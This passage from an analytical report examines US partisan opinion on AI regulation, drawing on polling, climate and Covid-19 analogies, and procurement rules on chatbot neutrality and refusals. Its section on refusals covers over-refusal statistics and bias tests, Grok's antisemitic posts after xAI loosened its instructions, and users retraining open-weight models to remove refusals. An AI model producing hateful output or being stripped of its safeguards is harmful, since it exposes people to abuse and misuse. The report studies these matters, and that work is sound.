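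Independent polls also find public support for regulation. A Fox News poll found that 77% of Republicans put protecting the public first, and the Annenberg survey found that majorities of both parties said the government had done too little. But independent polls sometimes find that one party's majority is much larger than the other's, a gap that advocates tend to play down.

Some age differences reverse from poll to poll. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than people over 60. Older people may be more uneasy about AI in general, while younger people may be more worried about what its speed will do to their careers, or the two pollsters may have reached different kinds of young people.

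### Most voters care more about other issues

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, started a new organisation in September 2026 and commissioned a poll for it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues that registered voters said they cared about. That result is easier to believe because a group that campaigns on AI had no reason to want it. Half of voters in the same poll thought AI was moving too fast.

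When an issue matters so little to people, their answers are less stable and politicians can more safely ignore them. In the Annenberg survey, a third of people weren't sure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI, although Congress had been fighting over that question for a year. People without a settled opinion may answer based on whichever word in the question is familiar, such as "China", "safety" or "Trump".

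Despite low interest in the issue, 56% of registered voters in November disapproved of how Trump was handling AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. In September, AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved. The two polls don't necessarily conflict, because nearly a fifth of the voters in November didn't take either side. Voters who disapprove of Trump's AI policy can still choose a candidate for other reasons.

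### How both parties can agree and still be far apart

Majorities of both parties can give the same answer even when the gap between the parties is large, in principle up to nearly 50 points. When Annenberg asked about regulation, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans answered "too little". Both "bipartisan support" and "a 24-point divide" describe that result correctly.

A Republican senator who voted for regulation would be siding with a narrow majority of Republican voters, but an opponent within the party could appeal to the 39% who think the government is doing enough. A Democratic senator would face almost no such risk. A partisan gap of any size can matter little if support is high enough in both parties. Export controls, for example, have an 11-point gap, but more than 60% of each party backs them.

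By this measure, voters are not especially divided over the safeguards that politicians have fought over most. Majorities in both parties support government testing, required review and export controls. Majorities in both also support a temporary ban on more powerful AI, but only when the alternative is no regulation. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between a ban and safety rules, only 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose the ban.

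### Is the pattern American?

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each person compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. The random variation shows how much each feature affects people's choices.

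In a study by Lundgren and Tallberg, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Whether people were on the left or the right made no difference to how much they supported regulation or what kind they wanted, although Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that people on the left would be keener on government rules. People who thought AI was risky or unpredictable cared more about safety, whatever their ideology.

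This suggests that people on the left and right don't automatically disagree about AI safety. But the experiment measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government, and included no question about party. Also, only 2,012 of the participants were American, so a division found only in the United States might not show up in the combined results.

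Democrats and Republicans may disagree about international rules. Americans as a whole had no clear preference between national and international regulation, while people in five of the other countries preferred international rules. Fox News also found Americans evenly split on working with other countries, at 51% to 49%, but about 6 in 10 Democrats were in favour and 6 in 10 Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. The lack of a clear preference between national and international regulation could hide a similar split between the parties.

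Party differences over AI are not unique to the United States, however, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's German results showed.

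## What happened when climate change and Covid-19 became partisan?

In 1997, 47% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats thought the effects of global warming had already begun, according to Gallup data in *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* (Dunlap, 2008). Most polls on AI now show a wider partisan gap than that one-point difference. By March 2026, the gap on warming had reached 54 points, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Covid-19 divided the parties much faster, within weeks of its arrival, and researchers could measure the effect on people's movements and later on deaths.

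### One poll question over thirty years

The table shows the share of each party that thought the effects of global warming had already begun. The 2001 and 2010 figures come from *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011), which analysed ten years of Gallup polls.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46% | 47% | R +1 |
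| 2001 | 60% | 49% | D +11 |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | D +35 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | D +41 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | D +54 |

Until 2008 the gap grew mostly because Democrats became more convinced. Their figure rose by 30 points in eleven years, while the Republican figure fell by 6. The Republican figure then dropped about 10 points between the 2008 and 2009 polls. Barack Obama had just become president, but a severe recession had also begun. Party can't explain the whole drop, because the Democratic figure also fell by about 8 points that year, although it later recovered and the Republican figure didn't.

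John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, supported limits on emissions, and Dunlap wondered that year whether he would influence his party's voters. The next poll showed no sign that he had, though he had lost the election by then.

Republicans' doubts about warming weren't simply due to not knowing what scientists thought. The share of Republicans who said most scientists believed warming was happening rose from 39% in 1997 to 56% in 2008, while the share who thought its effects had begun fell. McCright and Dunlap found that Democrats with more education were more likely to accept the science, but among Republicans education made little difference or lowered acceptance. Among conservatives who said they understood global warming very well, 36% thought its effects had begun, compared with 46% of other conservatives. People were rating their own understanding, so some of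 those who felt well informed may have been misinformed.

This seems to conflict with Tappin and McKay's finding that information about a policy weakens the effect of party cues, but their experiment gave people neutral information. A conservative who read a lot about climate in 2010 probably got much of their information from conservative politicians and commentators. Giving people facts about AI safeguards may therefore work better before the parties have offered their own versions.

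The parties are also much further apart on climate policy than on AI regulation. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little on climate change. The gap has been at least 51 points since Pew began asking in 2018, about twice the gap Annenberg found on AI.

### The 95–0 vote

In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on a climate treaty, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. ProPublica counts 54 Republicans and 41 Democrats in favour. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) lists votes in favour from Jesse Helms and James Inhofe on the right and Barbara Boxer and Paul Wellstone on the left.

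These senators had not agreed on much. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) stated that the United States should not sign a treaty that limited rich countries' emissions unless it also set new limits for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed signing one that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution mentioned "the need for global action on climate change" and did not dispute the science.

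The two sponsors of the Byrd-Hagel resolution had different reasons for it. Byrd argued that a global problem required global action, and hoped the vote would help American negotiators get a truly global treaty, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (1997), a think tank that opposes most environmental regulation. Hagel told the Senate that scientists had not come close to establishing that there was a problem, according to the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997). He also pointed out that trade unions, farmers and manufacturers all opposed the draft treaty. Their opposition gave Democrats from industrial states a reason to vote with him.

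When Congress later voted on cutting America's own emissions, the parties split. In 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap them, with eight Republicans in favour, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which included hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy, with no Republican votes in either chamber. A study quoted in CleanTechnica's *US Climate Change Denial & Polarization Inflated By Conservative Media Bias* says a "modest tendency" for Republicans in Congress to be less pro-environmental became "a chasm".

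The 1997 agreement never covered the question that later divided the parties, so it didn't exactly collapse. The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 to let states keep regulating AI has the same weakness, because it didn't settle which AI rules senators would accept.

Hagel also warned that China would overtake the United States as the largest emitter by 2015. He thought it made no sense to restrict American industry without also restricting China. In 1997 that argument appealed to many Democrats too. Opponents of AI regulation now make much the same argument against slowing American developers.

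### Who turned Republicans against climate science?

Many researchers blame industry and the conservative movement for the partisan divide over climate change. McCright and Dunlap write that from the early 1990s, conservative think tanks, some funded by oil and coal companies, promoted a few scientists who disputed the evidence. Republican leaders also promoted these scientists after winning Congress in 1994. Journalists who felt obliged to present both sides gave them more attention than their work deserved. *Sources and Amplifiers of Climate Change Denial* (Dunlap and Brulle, 2020) describes a campaign that first stressed uncertainty and later attacked climate science itself.

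The timing makes it hard to believe that the campaign persuaded voters directly. It had been going for several years by 1997, when Gallup still found no partisan gap. It may have needed more time, or it may have persuaded politicians first.

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) emphasise the role of Democrats more. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, then used software to track which politicians appeared in climate news between 1986 and 2014. Scepticism among Republicans rose and fell with cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. In *Unbalanced*, a later essay for the Breakthrough Institute, they write that the Democratic messages tended to come first.

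According to the essay, politicians appeared in about a quarter of climate news coverage around the time of the Kyoto treaty and in over half by 2014. Democrats nearly always supported climate science or action to cut emissions. Republicans were less consistent and appeared less often. While George W. Bush was president, fewer than 20% of Republican messages cast doubt on the science. In Obama's second term, more than 40% opposed either the science or policies to cut emissions.

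Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, released his film *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006. The next year he appeared in nearly a quarter of network television stories about climate change and more than half of those on Fox News. Republicans who followed the news therefore heard a lot about climate change from a politician most of them had probably voted against.

By contrast, groups and people who denied climate change never appeared in more than a quarter of articles. Stories that emphasised scientific uncertainty fell from about 45% of coverage in 1997 to 10% in 2014, while Republican voters were becoming more doubtful.

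Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online. Republicans became more sceptical of climate science when they read that Democratic politicians endorsed it. This supports the idea that opponents' cues can backfire, but it can't show how much of the change over twenty years those cues caused. Democrats talked most about the climate when Congress was considering expensive measures, so Republicans may have been reacting to the measures rather than to what Democrats said. The news figures also come from newspapers and television, while many conservatives listened to radio hosts such as Rush Limbaugh, whom McCright and Dunlap count among the main opponents of climate science.

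The two explanations are compatible. Merkley and Stecula accept that the industry campaign may have had an important influence on Republican politicians. This is consistent with a 2007 survey of members of Congress, cited by McCright and Dunlap, in which 95% of 41 Democrats said human-caused warming had been proved beyond reasonable doubt, compared with 13% of 31 Republicans. Republican voters were much less sceptical at the time. In 2008, 42% of them still thought warming was due mainly to human activity, but by 2026 this had fallen to 28%.

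Political leaders don't have this much influence on every scientific question. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that conservatives who followed the news were more likely to doubt climate change but no more likely to doubt evolution. Presumably people get their views on evolution from religion and family long before they hear a politician discuss it. Hardly anyone grew up with a view on testing frontier AI models, so political leaders can probably influence opinion on AI much as they do on climate change.

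If Merkley and Stecula are right, Democrats could make Republicans more doubtful about AI risk by talking about it often, even if Republican leaders said little. But Republicans have heard a different mix of messages about AI than about climate change. Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from company executives, and Trump has already told his supporters that the issue is a "hoax".

### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

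Disliking a proposed solution may also lead people to doubt that the problem exists. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this idea in four studies. In one, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a policy to address this. Some read about government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others about free-market solutions, such as new green technology.

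Duke Today (2014) describes an experiment in which people read a statement about how much temperatures would rise, along with a policy for addressing the problem. When the policy was regulation, 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55% when it was a free-market solution. The choice of policy made no difference to Democrats. Logically, it shouldn't have made any difference to Republicans either, because a proposed solution isn't evidence about how much temperatures will rise.

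People on the left made the same mistake about crime. Those who favoured gun control were more likely to play down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The 33-point difference among Republicans is large, but the experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each, so the true effect could be much smaller. The reaction is also sometimes rational. If the people who warn about a problem have wanted the same remedy for years, others can sensibly wonder whether they are exaggerating. Doubts about a problem can be hard to separate from objections to its remedy. In his speech, Hagel argued both that the science was unclear and that the treaty would be ruinous, and we can't tell which belief came first.

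Someone who thinks licensing would destroy free software may likewise prefer to believe that AI models aren't very dangerous. There is little sign of this among Republican voters so far. Hardly any of them dismissed the risk of losing control of AI in the AI Policy Institute's poll, but the question didn't mention any particular law, so they had no remedy to object to. Trump's "hoax" post fits the pattern better, because he rejected both the danger and new guardrails. But he also had another reason to call the warnings false, since shares in AI companies were falling.

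### Covid-19 and distancing

People's opinions on climate change had few immediate consequences for them, but someone who acted on a party's view of Covid-19 could be in hospital two weeks later.

In 2020 Gollwitzer and colleagues used location data from about 15 million smartphones a day to measure how much Americans cut back on travel and visits. Between March and May, people in counties that had voted for Trump in 2016 distanced 14% less than people in counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton. Party predicted distancing better than the local number of cases, population density or income did. The gap widened over those months and remained where stay-at-home orders were in force.

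County figures can't show which residents stayed at home. A county that voted for Trump by 60 to 40 contains many Democrats, and the people who went out might have been nurses and lorry drivers of either party. Republican counties also differ from Democratic ones in ways that are hard to measure, such as the jobs people do.

### Deaths before and after the vaccines

Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, avoided the first of these problems by studying individuals. They matched Florida and Ohio death records to the two states' 2017 voter files, yielding 538,159 deaths of people aged 25 and over between 2018 and 2021. They used the deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many people of each party, age group and county would normally have died each week, and counted deaths above that number as excess deaths.

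Between March 2020 and March 2021, before all adults could get a vaccine, deaths were 19.4% above normal among Republicans and 18.8% above normal among Democrats. From April to December 2021, once they could, the figures were 25.8% for Republicans and 18.1% for Democrats. After adjusting for age and state, Wallace and colleagues found no significant gap in the first period and a gap of 7.7 percentage points in the second.

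The timing is the best evidence that differences in vaccination caused the gap. If Republicans had died more often only because of worse health or insurance, the gap should have appeared in 2020 as well. The gap was also largest in counties where few people were vaccinated, and it nearly disappeared in counties where most were.

But Wallace and colleagues didn't know who had been vaccinated, and they point out that a new variant might have been more dangerous to people with particular health problems. The results also varied by state and age. Most of the gap came from Ohio, and Florida's Republicans did not have a significantly higher excess death rate over the whole pandemic. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher rate. An earlier version of the study, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, put the gap after vaccines became available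 at 10.4 points. The size of the estimate therefore depends on the method, but both versions found that the gap widened sharply.

Republican counties distanced less in the spring of 2020, but Republicans didn't die at a higher rate than Democrats until 2021. One explanation is that distancing also protects other people, while a vaccine mainly protects the person who takes it. A careful Democrat in a county where few people distanced could still catch the virus from neighbours, so the harm reached both parties. AI safeguards are more like distancing in this respect, because a filter that stopped someone making a dangerous virus would protect people of both parties.

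### Could Trump change Republicans' minds?

The Covid-19 vaccines could easily have become a Republican achievement, because the Trump administration had paid companies billions of dollars to develop and make them quickly. But by the time most adults could get one, Joe Biden was president and was running the campaign to persuade people to take it.

In 2021 Pink and colleagues tested whether Republican leaders could still persuade Republicans to get vaccinated against Covid-19. They showed 1,480 Republicans endorsements of the vaccine either by prominent Republicans, including a video of Trump, or by Democrats, including a video of Biden. A third group saw no endorsement. Among unvaccinated participants, those who saw the Republican endorsements reported intentions to get vaccinated that were 5.7% higher than those who saw no endorsement and 7% higher than those who saw the Democratic ones.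 The Democratic endorsements also made Republicans less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated, a backlash like the one Merkley and Stecula found on climate change.

People who say in a survey that they will get vaccinated may never do it, so Larsen and colleagues ran a larger test that October. They spent $100,000 on YouTube advertisements in 1,014 randomly chosen counties, using clips of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News, and compared vaccinations there with those in other counties. They estimated that the advertisements led to about 103 extra vaccinations per county, or roughly 104,000 in total, at about a dollar each. But even if the advertisements had no effect, a result at least this large would occur by chance almost one time in ten.

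These experiments suggest that a trusted leader can weaken a political association after it has formed, but only a little. Even when Trump recommended the vaccine in person, at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of his supporters booed.

### Comparing AI with climate and Covid-19

| | Climate change | Covid-19 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Governments, energy companies and, to some extent, everyone | Individuals for vaccines and distancing; governments for closures | A few developers and governments |
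| Visibility of harm | Gradual and easy to confuse with ordinary weather | Mass deaths within weeks | Some misuse and job losses; no mass catastrophe so far |
| Who pays | Oil, coal and gas companies and their customers | Closed businesses and their workers; taxpayers for vaccines | Developers, chipmakers and some users |
| Expert opinion | Broad agreement that people cause warming | Broad agreement on vaccines, less on closures | Disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is |
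| Speed | No gap in 1997; 41 points by 2010 | A gap in behaviour within weeks | Modest gaps on most safeguards four years after ChatGPT |

The climate split was slow to appear, which is a reason not to be too reassured by polls on AI. Climate change reached the national agenda in 1988, when the scientist James Hansen testified to the Senate, according to Dunlap and Brulle. Nine years later, Gallup still found no gap between the parties. ChatGPT is only four years old, so AI could follow the same course. But climate and Covid-19 are familiar examples because they became partisan, and plenty of technical subjects never do. We can learn from these two cases how a split happens, but not how likely one is.

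Expert agreement didn't prevent the split over climate, which widened as the evidence grew stronger. The climate analogy can be unfair, though, because AI researchers disagree much more about how dangerous AI is. Someone who doubts that AI will escape human control is taking a side in an open argument, and it would be wrong to equate that with denying human-caused warming, which was a well-established result in 2026.

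Oil and coal companies funded efforts to cast doubt on the harm their products caused, whereas several leading AI companies have publicly warned about the dangers of theirs. Sceptics of AI safety can therefore accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger to win favourable rules, as David Sacks did with Anthropic. Climate sceptics questioned motives too, though the suspicion is stronger when those giving the warning sell the product. An article by the physicist Fred Singer, which Hagel had printed in the Senate's record, suggested that scientists who doubted the climate warnings could lose their research grants.

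A serious AI accident might not unite the parties in the way some people hope. Visible changes in the climate do have some effect on opinion. Gallup found that after the unusually warm winters of 2012, 2016 and 2017, the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming was at least five points higher than the year before. But hundreds of thousands of deaths from Covid-19 didn't stop the parties from dividing over the vaccine. People who agreed that an AI accident had happened could still disagree about who was to blame and what to do next.

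The Covid-19 analogy is weakest on who makes the decision. Millions of Republicans who distrusted the vaccine refused it, but AI companies choose the safeguards on their models. Neither Republican nor Democratic users can switch off Anthropic's biology filters or install them in Grok. The deaths in Ohio are evidence that party can affect even a decision about one's own survival, but they don't show that it affects executives' decisions about safeguards in the same way. Executives have to consider lawsuits, customers and government contracts, whatever party they vote for.

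Climate is a closer match for AI safety than Covid-19 is, because governments and large companies make most of the important decisions. But AI safeguards can change much faster. A developer can add or remove a filter in a day, and the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline with one letter. Cutting emissions means replacing power stations, cars and factories over decades, and a new president can't quickly undo what companies have already built. Because so few people make the decisions about AI, a change of mind in one company or one administration could affect safeguards long before a partisan gap appeared among voters.

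## Have political complaints changed what chatbots refuse?

In 2025 several developers loosened their chatbots' limits on political subjects, while limits on help with biological weapons became stricter. Conservative complaints about "woke AI" may have caused the loosening. Their influence would be easiest to see in government purchasing, where a complaint can become a contract requirement.

### What the government asks of vendors

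President Trump's July 2025 order tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. One of its examples of bias is a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races.

The order bans less than its title suggests. It says developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, and it allows even those if the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A vendor can disclose such judgments by sharing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

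In December 2025, the White House budget director set out how vendors should show that they comply. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) directs agencies to get at least four things from each vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask which outputs the safety filters block and request the results of bias tests, such as tests that compare pairs of political prompts.

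The guidance sets no passing score and does not require vendors to remove safety filters. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It does not cover the chatbots that companies offer to the public, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The Energy Department went further in May 2026. The contract clause in its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) defines neutrality as not systematically favouring any party or ideology by default, whether or not the bias is intended. ChatGPT's apparently accidental refusal to praise Trump in 2023 could have breached that clause, although it would arguably have complied with the order itself. Vendors must test for bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and check again every year. They must also give notice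 before changing safety policies in ways likely to affect the model's neutrality, accuracy or safety. The department can withhold payment from a vendor that doesn't correct a breach.

### The draft ban on refusals

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, came closest to regulating refusals directly. Its March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, said that an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft appeared soon after the government's dispute with Anthropic over military use.

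The draft made no exception for safety. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens is normally a company's own policy, so the ban would have covered both it and a refusal to write a political joke. The draft explicitly did not require vendors to retrain their models. In *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements*, Gibson Dunn infers from this that the ban was aimed at filters added on top of a model rather than at behaviour the model had learned, though the firm thinks the practical difference may be small. The ban would have applied only to government work, so a federal virologist could have demanded an answer that the public version of the same chatbot would still refuse.

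The GSA dropped the ban in its second draft, in June, but made the neutrality rule stricter. The new draft required vendors to "ensure" neutrality rather than just make "commercial efforts" towards it (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). It no longer named diversity policies as an example of dogma, but it still barred vendors from embedding partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026).

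Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then removed most of the neutrality language from the final clause. Vendors need only make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when someone asks for facts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. As in the March draft, vendors must also report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails.

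Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, responded to the result with "Hallelujah" and said the changes showed how unworkable the neutrality requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less relieved. She told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that officials could label any content "ideological" and then refuse to work with the company.

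The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so it is too recent to explain changes developers made in 2025. The July order came early enough to have influenced some of them. But a company could satisfy the order with documents, or with special instructions for government users, without changing its public chatbot.

### What developers changed

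In February 2025, five months before the order, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and announced a commitment to "intellectual freedom". Its models were to discuss controversial subjects instead of avoiding them. The announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, kept instructions for building a bomb off limits. Trump had been in office for three weeks, and OpenAI denied to the news site TechCrunch that it was trying to please his administration.

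Meta reported the clearest drop in refusals. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that the model refused under 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. It also reported that in less than 1% of cases, Llama 4 answered one side and refused the other. Meta chose the questions and ran the tests itself. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had apologised in January 2025 for "too much censorship" on the company's social networks.

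In October 2025 OpenAI published a bias evaluation in which GPT-5 scored 30% better than earlier models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models* reports that the test covers five kinds of bias, one of which is unjustified refusal of political questions. The 30% figure combines all five, so it doesn't show how much refusals fell. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that the models stayed close to objective on neutral questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the test as the result of a "months-long effort", which may have begun before or after the July order.

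xAI made its changes most openly. In July 2025 a user of X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day a new version gave low birth rates as the answer, according to Brookings. That month xAI also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and the antisemitic posts followed. Musk had shown that a company can change a chatbot's politics overnight, but also that it can't easily control what else changes.

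### Scoring a pair of prompts

Anthropic also began reporting on political bias before the July order, and has done so for each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. It tests for bias with pairs of requests that differ only in their politics. For example, one might ask for an essay arguing that the minimum wage should rise, and the other for an essay arguing that it should not.

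Suppose the model writes three detailed paragraphs in favour of a rise, but only one against it, consisting mostly of warnings that the subject is contested. Neither answer is a refusal, and someone who saw only the second might think it was just cautious. A second model grades the pair by comparing the answers and estimating the probability that they are equally helpful. The pair fails if that estimate is below a set threshold. A model that passes 94 of 100 pairs scores 94% for even-handedness.

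In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 94% of the pairs, GPT-5 passed 89% and Llama 4 passed 66%. A model could pass every pair by refusing both requests, so Anthropic measures refusals separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests and Llama 4 refused 9%, the most of any model in the test. Meta had reported that Llama 4 refused less than 2%. Both figures can be right, because a model may answer a question about abortion but decline to write a one-sided essay about it.

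Claude was the main grader in a comparison that included Claude itself, so Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether graders count such responses as answers.

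The budget office's guidance gives paired political prompts as an example of a bias test. It came out a month after Anthropic published these results, so the government may have copied the test from the industry.

### Did the models move?

Developers' tests can't settle whether chatbots have shifted to the right, because each company uses its own questions and definition of bias. Researchers at Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in late 2025 and compared the results with those of a similar 2024 analysis. They asked each question in a new chat, repeated it three times and pressed the chatbot up to five times if it refused.

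Only Grok had clearly moved to the right. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama still leaned left. Grok's shift showed up on the Political Compass Test, but a Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". The chatbot on Trump's social network, Truth Social, also leaned left. It cited conservative news outlets but ran on technology from another company, Perplexity.

Gemini and Claude stood out for their refusals. Gemini consistently declined to take the quizzes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than Claude Sonnet 4 had. Claude's increase would be surprising if complaints about censorship were simply making chatbots refuse less. But the quizzes asked for the chatbot's own preferences, and a company that wants a neutral chatbot has good reason to stop it from giving any. A demand for neutrality can therefore make chatbots refuse less often when users want information but more often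 when they want the chatbot's opinion.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested whether people on both sides find a chatbot's ordinary answers fair, which quizzes can't measure. They put 200 questions adapted from Reddit posts, on 20 issues such as abortion and gun control, to models from five companies. They then had 7,434 Americans rate the answers without knowing which model had written them.

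Their definition of neutrality has two steps. First, discard any answer if another answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier. Then choose the one with the smallest difference between the two sides' approval:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \left| s_1(y) - s_2(y) \right|$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the frontier, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are each side's average approval on a scale from 0 to 1. The first step matters because both sides could dislike an evasive answer equally, so a refusal may have no slant and still fail this test.

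| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, told to give both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's answers were almost perfectly balanced on average, though they leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation. Liberals liked them much less than the other models' answers, and conservatives didn't like them any more than the others. Both groups liked the answers from the balanced version of GPT more than Grok's.

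Stray and colleagues found the widest gap in GPT's ordinary answers, although OpenAI had reported a large fall in bias the previous autumn. Both results can be true because GPT's gap may have been even wider before, and a single survey can't show whether it changed. Ten months after the order, four of the five companies' models still gave answers that liberals liked better. Participants also approved less of answers to charged questions, the kind on which OpenAI had found the most bias.

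On average, people's approval of the two-sided answers was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers written to support their own side. The main exception was abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26% lower. Some people object to hearing the other side at all, and one participant complained that on school vouchers "There are not two sides".

### Biology and cyberattacks

Developers tightened their catastrophic-risk safeguards in the same months that they loosened their political ones. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new filters to stop it from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, described the filters as a precaution, taken because Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would be dangerous without them. In July, six days before the "woke AI" order, OpenAI released ChatGPT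 agent with its strictest biology safeguards to date, for much the same reason.

Chatbots' growing capability explains these changes better than politics does, because a chatbot that knows little about viruses needs no special filter. The administration that attacked "woke AI" also listed biosecurity among the tasks of its renamed testing centre, and conservatives' examples of censorship were mostly about race, gender and Trump. Neither the July order nor the budget office's guidance treats a refusal to help with a weapon as ideological bias.

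The GSA's March 2026 draft would have forbidden refusals based on any discretionary policy, whether the policy limited political or biological content. A complaint about one kind of refusal could therefore have affected the other. The draft was withdrawn after just over three months and never took effect. Vendors had objected to many parts of it, so its withdrawal doesn't prove that officials had changed their minds about safety filters.

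Three months after that draft, the government pushed in the opposite direction. Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5, which made it refuse more requests, before the Commerce Department lifted its controls. This is the strongest evidence here that government pressure changed what a chatbot refuses.

Even xAI, which campaigned hardest against political limits, has kept its biology safeguards. A Chinese case helps show that such safeguards don't depend on American parties. The developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The new model was still much better at hacking than the previous one, which scored 33%.

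Moonshot tried to keep the model from learning the skill at all, so this isn't strictly a refusal. That approach makes sense for a company that publishes its models' weights, since users who retrain such a model to stop refusing would still have to teach it the missing knowledge. Moonshot said it wanted to limit misuse. It may also have had the Chinese government or foreign customers in mind, but an argument between Republicans and Democrats probably didn't influence the decision.

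### Other explanations

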